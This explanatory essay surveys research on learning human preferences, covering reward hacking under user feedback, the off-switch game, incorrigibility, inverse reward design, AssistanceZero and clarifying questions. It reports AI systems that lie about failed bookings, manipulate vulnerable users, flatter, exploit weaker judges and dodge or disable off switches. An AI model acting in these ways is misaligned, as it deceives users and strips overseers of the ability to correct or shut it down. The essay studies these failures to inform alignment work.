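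Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, and the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In simulated therapy, even when only 2 per cent of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful habits, it learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

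Real people's judgements can mislead in the same way. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human preferences raised a model's performance as judged by human evaluators by 9.4 points, while its true performance fell by 1.8 points.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who tried it before the launch seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

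In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback, and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this could help or hurt. A system that looks further ahead can predict that clickbait will lose the user's trust. But it can also find slower ways to change people, and has more time to benefit from those changes, as with Bob.

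In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured the effect on mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash to convince a weaker judge that its solutions were right. The judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers added a critic that argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for training on the true answers. But the critic could exploit the judge too, because without a word limit its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right.

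A judge that is harder to convince may not solve the problem. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors and persuade a simulated juror to convict. Training increased their use of false information and misrepresentation, especially when the juror was harder to persuade. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the stronger judge accepted a fluent solution that incorrectly added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

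Anchoring some of the reward to facts the model can't change seems to work better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that trained for long enough learned to make its evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse. A mathematics problem has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the evaluator. A learner inferring someone's preferences would need a similar anchor, which means some evidence about those preferences that its own actions couldn't affect.

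## Does uncertainty about the objective make an assistant ask and defer?

A learner that can steer people's answers may push for the ones it favours, and it may also have a reason to avoid hearing from people at all. In an essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, Christiano describes a robot delivering an item from a shop. The robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to the user wanting the item at home and a 40 per cent chance to the user wanting it at the office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user will say so if they see the robot going the wrong way.

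### What the user's answer is worth

Suppose the robot picks the single reward that best explains what it has seen, and maximises that. Under this reward, only home delivery has value, so going home unseen is worth 1 and delivering to the office is worth 0. Passing the restaurant is worth 0.6, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the user will redirect the robot to the office. The robot would take a detour around the user even if it reduced the reward by up to 0.4.

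Averaging the two rewards doesn't solve the problem. Under the average, home is worth 0.6 and the office 0.4, so going home unseen is worth 0.6 and passing the restaurant is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The robot still avoids the user, though it would now give up at most 0.08 of reward to do so.

The solution is to keep both rewards and score each outcome by what the robot will believe after hearing the answer. If the user says "office", office delivery is worth 1. Passing the restaurant is then worth 1 whichever answer the user gives, compared with 0.6 for going home unseen, so the robot should accept a loss of up to 0.4 in reward to ask. Christiano's version defines the robot's utility as the expected utility given everything it will ever observe, including future answers. This approach is safe only if the answers are evidence about a preference that the robot can't change.

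Christiano also suggests teaching the robot the user's preferences about how it does its task. Any user would tell it not to dodge them, and it can learn this the same way it learns where to deliver. This approach is less principled, but it suits a robot that can't do the full calculation.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies similar reasoning to an assistant that a person may want to switch off. Its model is a small case of CIRL, the game in which both parties share a reward that only the person knows. The assistant is considering one action. It can take it immediately, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

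Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The person knows which, but makes the wrong choice with probability e.

| Assistant's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a person who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

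Waiting is best when 6 − 10e is more than 2, which means e is below 0.4. The assistant would also be wrong with probability 0.4 if it acted on its best guess. More generally, suppose the action is as good in one case as it is bad in the other, and the assistant thinks it is good with probability p above one half. The assistant should then wait when e is below 1 − p, meaning that the person makes mistakes less often than the assistant would.

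Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the person's choice carries information about which it is. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time, it would carry no such information, so waiting for it would be worth only 1 and the assistant should act at once. For the same reason, a self-driving car should not defer to a toddler riding alone.

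People may also err more when less is at stake. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 almost never misjudges an action worth 10 or −10. If the action were worth 0.1 or −0.1, they would err 45 per cent of the time, and the assistant would go ahead without them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the assistant may hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the assistant's choice depends on five statistics.

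The model assumes that waiting has no penalty. If each interruption lowered the payoff by 1, the assistant in the example would wait only when e was below 0.3. The model also assumes that the assistant can get information only from the person. Suppose instead that e is 0.1 and the assistant can run a test that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Acting on the test is worth 5.5 on average, while leaving the decision to the person is worth 5. Whatever the test shows, the assistant will then be more reliable than the person and have no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an assistant might disable its off switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

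### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that an assistant may not defer even to a person who never errs. In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. The assistant has a program that works on one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations of computer version and program version are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

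| | Program for version 1 | Program for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which program they are approving. The best they can do is approve on version 2 and refuse on version 1, which earns 1 on average. The pair earn 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1 programs at once and waits only with version 2 programs. The best assistant therefore acts without the person's approval half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

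If the assistant could tell the person everything it had observed, it could always defer. But Garber and colleagues describe cases where giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange limited messages, makes the best assistant defer less.

### Deference that fades

Even if the assistant defers at first, each answer can make the next one less valuable. Suppose e is 0.1 in the original example and the person approves the action. The assistant's belief that the action is good rises from 60 to 93 per cent. It now expects to be wrong 7 per cent of the time and expects the person to be wrong 10 per cent of the time, so if the same choice comes up again, it acts without waiting. If the person then tried to stop it, the assistant would think there was a 60 per cent chance that they were mistaken.

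Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for an assistant whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with the better of acting and switching off, waiting gains

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here π′ measures how steeply the person's probability of approval rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the person overrides the assistant's best guess. The second term is what the assistant would lose if overrides came at random. As the assistant learns, σ² shrinks and the first term vanishes, but a person who makes mistakes still sometimes overrides a correct guess. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, with an imperfect person, an assistant keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

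Hadfield-Menell discussed this objection with Filan, who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI. One reply was that an assistant doesn't need an off switch if its inference was set up correctly and its uncertainty is really gone. That reply is right in the example, because the assistant makes fewer mistakes than the person, but only if the original figures of 60 and 10 per cent were accurate.

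Another reply was that preferences may drift. If the assistant assumes a 5 per cent chance that the person's view of the action has reversed since they approved it, its confidence falls to 89 per cent and it waits again. If it assumes a 3 per cent chance, it still acts alone. The assistant therefore keeps deferring only if its designers build a high enough chance of drift into its model.

Designers could also make the assistant more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the assistant less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

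### When the prior is wrong

If the assistant in the example started out 99 per cent sure instead of 60, it would bypass anyone who erred more than 1 per cent of the time. With a person who errs 5 per cent of the time, it would earn 2 on average when it could have earned 5.5.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can stop a person's instructions from changing what an assistant does. In its example, an assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. One assistant in ten has a sign error that makes it calculate 54 where the true value is −50. A faulty assistant can still learn from instructions which kind of person it is serving, but it chooses the risky action for both kinds. One game in twenty pairs a faulty assistant with a person for whom that action is worth −50,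 which lowers the average by 2.5 per game. The other games add at most 1.9 to the average, so the person would do better without the assistant.

An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty assistant calculates that shutting down would be a loss. Carey then considers an assistant with a fixed rule to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and shut down any assistant that disobeys. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty assistant will take a route where the switch doesn't work if one is available.

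Rewarding the assistant for shutting down does not solve the problem either. If the reward is large, even assistants without the error shut themselves down. If it exactly matches the reward the assistant would otherwise expect, a faulty assistant stays near the switch when avoiding it would bring slightly less reward, and avoids it when that would bring slightly more.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan about later work with Smitha Milli on a repeated version of the game, in which a person recommends one of ten actions in each round. When the assistant's model contained every feature that mattered to the person, following its own estimate worked better than obeying. Irrelevant extra features did little harm. But when features were missing, the assistant could become confidently wrong, and sometimes disobeyed in the first round. Hadfield-Menell concluded that the assistant should obey for a long initial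 period unless its designers are confident they have identified the relevant features.

That work also proposed a safeguard in which the assistant obeys for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicted the person's orders. If the predictions were poor, it obeys from then on. Carey's counterexample is an assistant that treats two different actions as the same. It predicts every order perfectly, so it passes the check, but it then always carries out the wrong action, even when the right one is to shut down.

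The two sides largely agree that the theorem about deference needs a prior that covers whatever might go wrong. Carey argues that an off switch is meant for cases where the designers have made a mistake, so it shouldn't depend on their getting everything right. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in an assistant that has no incentive to remove it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that current methods can't track uncertainty well enough for very advanced systems, and that building today's systems as assistance games wouldn't meaningfully reduce existential risk by itself.

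*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a different approach, proposed by Thornley, in which the assistant has no preference between longer and shorter runs. This approach would not require uncertainty about the objective.

An assistant can also be impossible to correct without any programming error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants one of two shapes. Shape A requires the next block to go at the side, while for shape B it can go at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that people act naturally and choose at random between equally good moves, a block at the side raises its belief in A from b to

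$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If b starts at 20 per cent, it rises only to 33 per cent. The robot then completes shape B, and it does the same if the person puts the block on top, so a person who wants shape A cannot stop it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person is teaching it. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean A. They prove that, for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning is enough to produce the best joint strategy. They argue that this reasoning also makes the robot easier to control, even if its model of people is inaccurate. But a person who wants B and casually puts the block at the side will get shape A, which is the kind of mistake Milli and Dragan warned about.

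### Treating a stated objective as evidence

People often give a system its objective by writing down a reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the system treats this stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. If r is the true reward and r̃ the stated one, then

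$$P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto e^{\beta\, G_r(\tilde r)},$$

where G_r(r̃) is the true reward that a system would collect in the training environment by maximising r̃. The system uses Bayes' rule to work back from r̃ to r.

Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of a robot that collects pots of gold in a park with dirt paths and grass. Its owners later send it to Hawaii, which has lava. The park had no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same there whatever value the designer had given lava. The value is therefore no evidence of what the designer thinks about lava, even if it is a precise number.

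Knowing this doesn't by itself make the robot careful. Suppose crossing the lava saves 2 compared with going around, and the robot thinks the lava itself is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Crossing gains 2 on average, so a robot that maximises average reward crosses. In the worst case crossing loses 8, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around.

Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at such caution failed because the inferred rewards contained arbitrary constants. These constants have no effect on behaviour, but they often determined which reward looked worst. Hadfield-Menell fixed this by choosing a reference point to which every reward assigns the same value. The reference point also determines what the robot does when it is very unsure, so the designer has to decide that behaviour in advance.

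The robot can also ask about the objective. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer compares several reward functions and picks the one that works best in the training environment. The system chooses the comparison it expects to learn most from. These queries compare whole objectives, whereas the comparison queries discussed earlier compare stretches of behaviour. The options can all be flawed, and a choice between two poor routes may reveal a trade-off that the best route would not. The designer can also answer feature queries by setting particular reward weights while the others stay fixed, a method also described in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023).

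The active method substantially outperformed the original in new environments. But if the training park contains no lava, two rewards that differ only in the value they give lava produce the same behaviour there, so the designer has no basis for choosing between them unless someone thinks to add lava.

### An assistant that helps build houses

Early experiments with assistance games used small grids and fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and the assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the person can see the plan. They earn a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

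They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, the assistant's guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, then uses those predictions to plan. With the same simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house, compared with at most 7 per cent for any version of PPO.

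The assistant also needs a model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models, using recordings of five people building houses. The models that only maximised reward, including one close to Boltzmann-rational, predicted real people's actions badly and produced the worst assistants. Combining imitation of the recordings with some planning gave the best results.

They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's coding tools and chatbots. One predicted the person's next action and took it when confident. The other had further training to imitate an expert human helper. The table shows average results with a simulated person, who on average completed at least 90 per cent of the house in nearly every case.

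| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates a helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with three helpers. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong blocks. Nobody had programmed this response to correction, which is some evidence that uncertainty about the goal can produce such behavior. The study didn't include an assistant trained on people's ratings, as most chatbots are, because that method was hard to apply to this game.

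*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the person and assistant get an average reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would get. Guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable under a standard assumption. The person's preferences can change between rounds, but the person must follow an algorithm too and the assistant must see the reward after every round, and real assistants can't count on either.

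### When language models ask

Language models often don't ask when a request is unclear. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models ambiguous tasks to carry out with software tools. In 38.8 per cent of 495 runs, the model changed something before asking what the user meant. On clear tasks, the models asked unnecessary questions in 2.6 to 17.3 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

One reason may be that models can't tell when they need to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from programming tasks and found that models struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones. However, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise an ambiguous question and still rarely ask about it. Giving them relevant documents made their answers more accurate but also made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

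Asking helps. In *Ambig-SWE*, models that interacted with the user performed up to 74 per cent better on tasks with incomplete instructions than models that didn't. Choosing questions well can also reduce the number needed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask programmers only for information that was likely to affect the result and that they could probably provide. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37 per cent with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

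Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the logic of the delivery robot example directly. Their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to list a few things the user might mean and rate how likely each one is. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its response. It asks only if the improvement is larger than the penalty for asking. Under this rule, the delivery robot would ask whenever the penalty was less than 0.4.

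REVOIR was tested on household tasks where users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 per cent, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only about an eleventh as many questions.

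On ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, those methods were almost as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. A question can reduce uncertainty about the user without changing what the assistant should do. When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, since answering first would reveal the same information. By contrast, ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings, even when they had only one chance to answer.

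### How these systems differ from the formal models

In the off-switch game, an assistant that is uncertain enough will defer because its calculation favours deferring. Ordinary language models have no explicit list of possible objectives to calculate with, so whether they ask depends on what their training rewarded. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that these models can recognise uncertainty without acting on it, and recommends rewarding them for expressing uncertainty and asking questions.

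REVOIR does make the calculation, but it approximates every step. It looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with another. In the experiments on factual questions, it considered five interpretations at a time, and the same language model proposed them, simulated the user and judged the results. If none of the interpretations is right, REVOIR can be confidently wrong, like Carey's assistant. The users it was tested with were also simulated, though with a different model of the user from the one REVOIR used to plan.

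AssistanceZero learned its prior from a collection of houses, and the test houses came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show how the assistant would respond to someone who wanted to build something quite different. The assistant also couldn't ask questions in words, and it had no off switch to protect or disable. The experiments with language models test whether a model asks about an unclear request, not whether it accepts a shutdown when it is confident it is right.

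Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest training language models in assistance games. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over many turns, and another model would judge whether the task was complete. The assistant would gain by asking questions, and would gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would be given the real task. But the judge would also be a model, and the assistant could learn to exploit it during training. For programming, they propose tests that the user can't see, so that the assistant has a reason to fix bugs the user would never notice.
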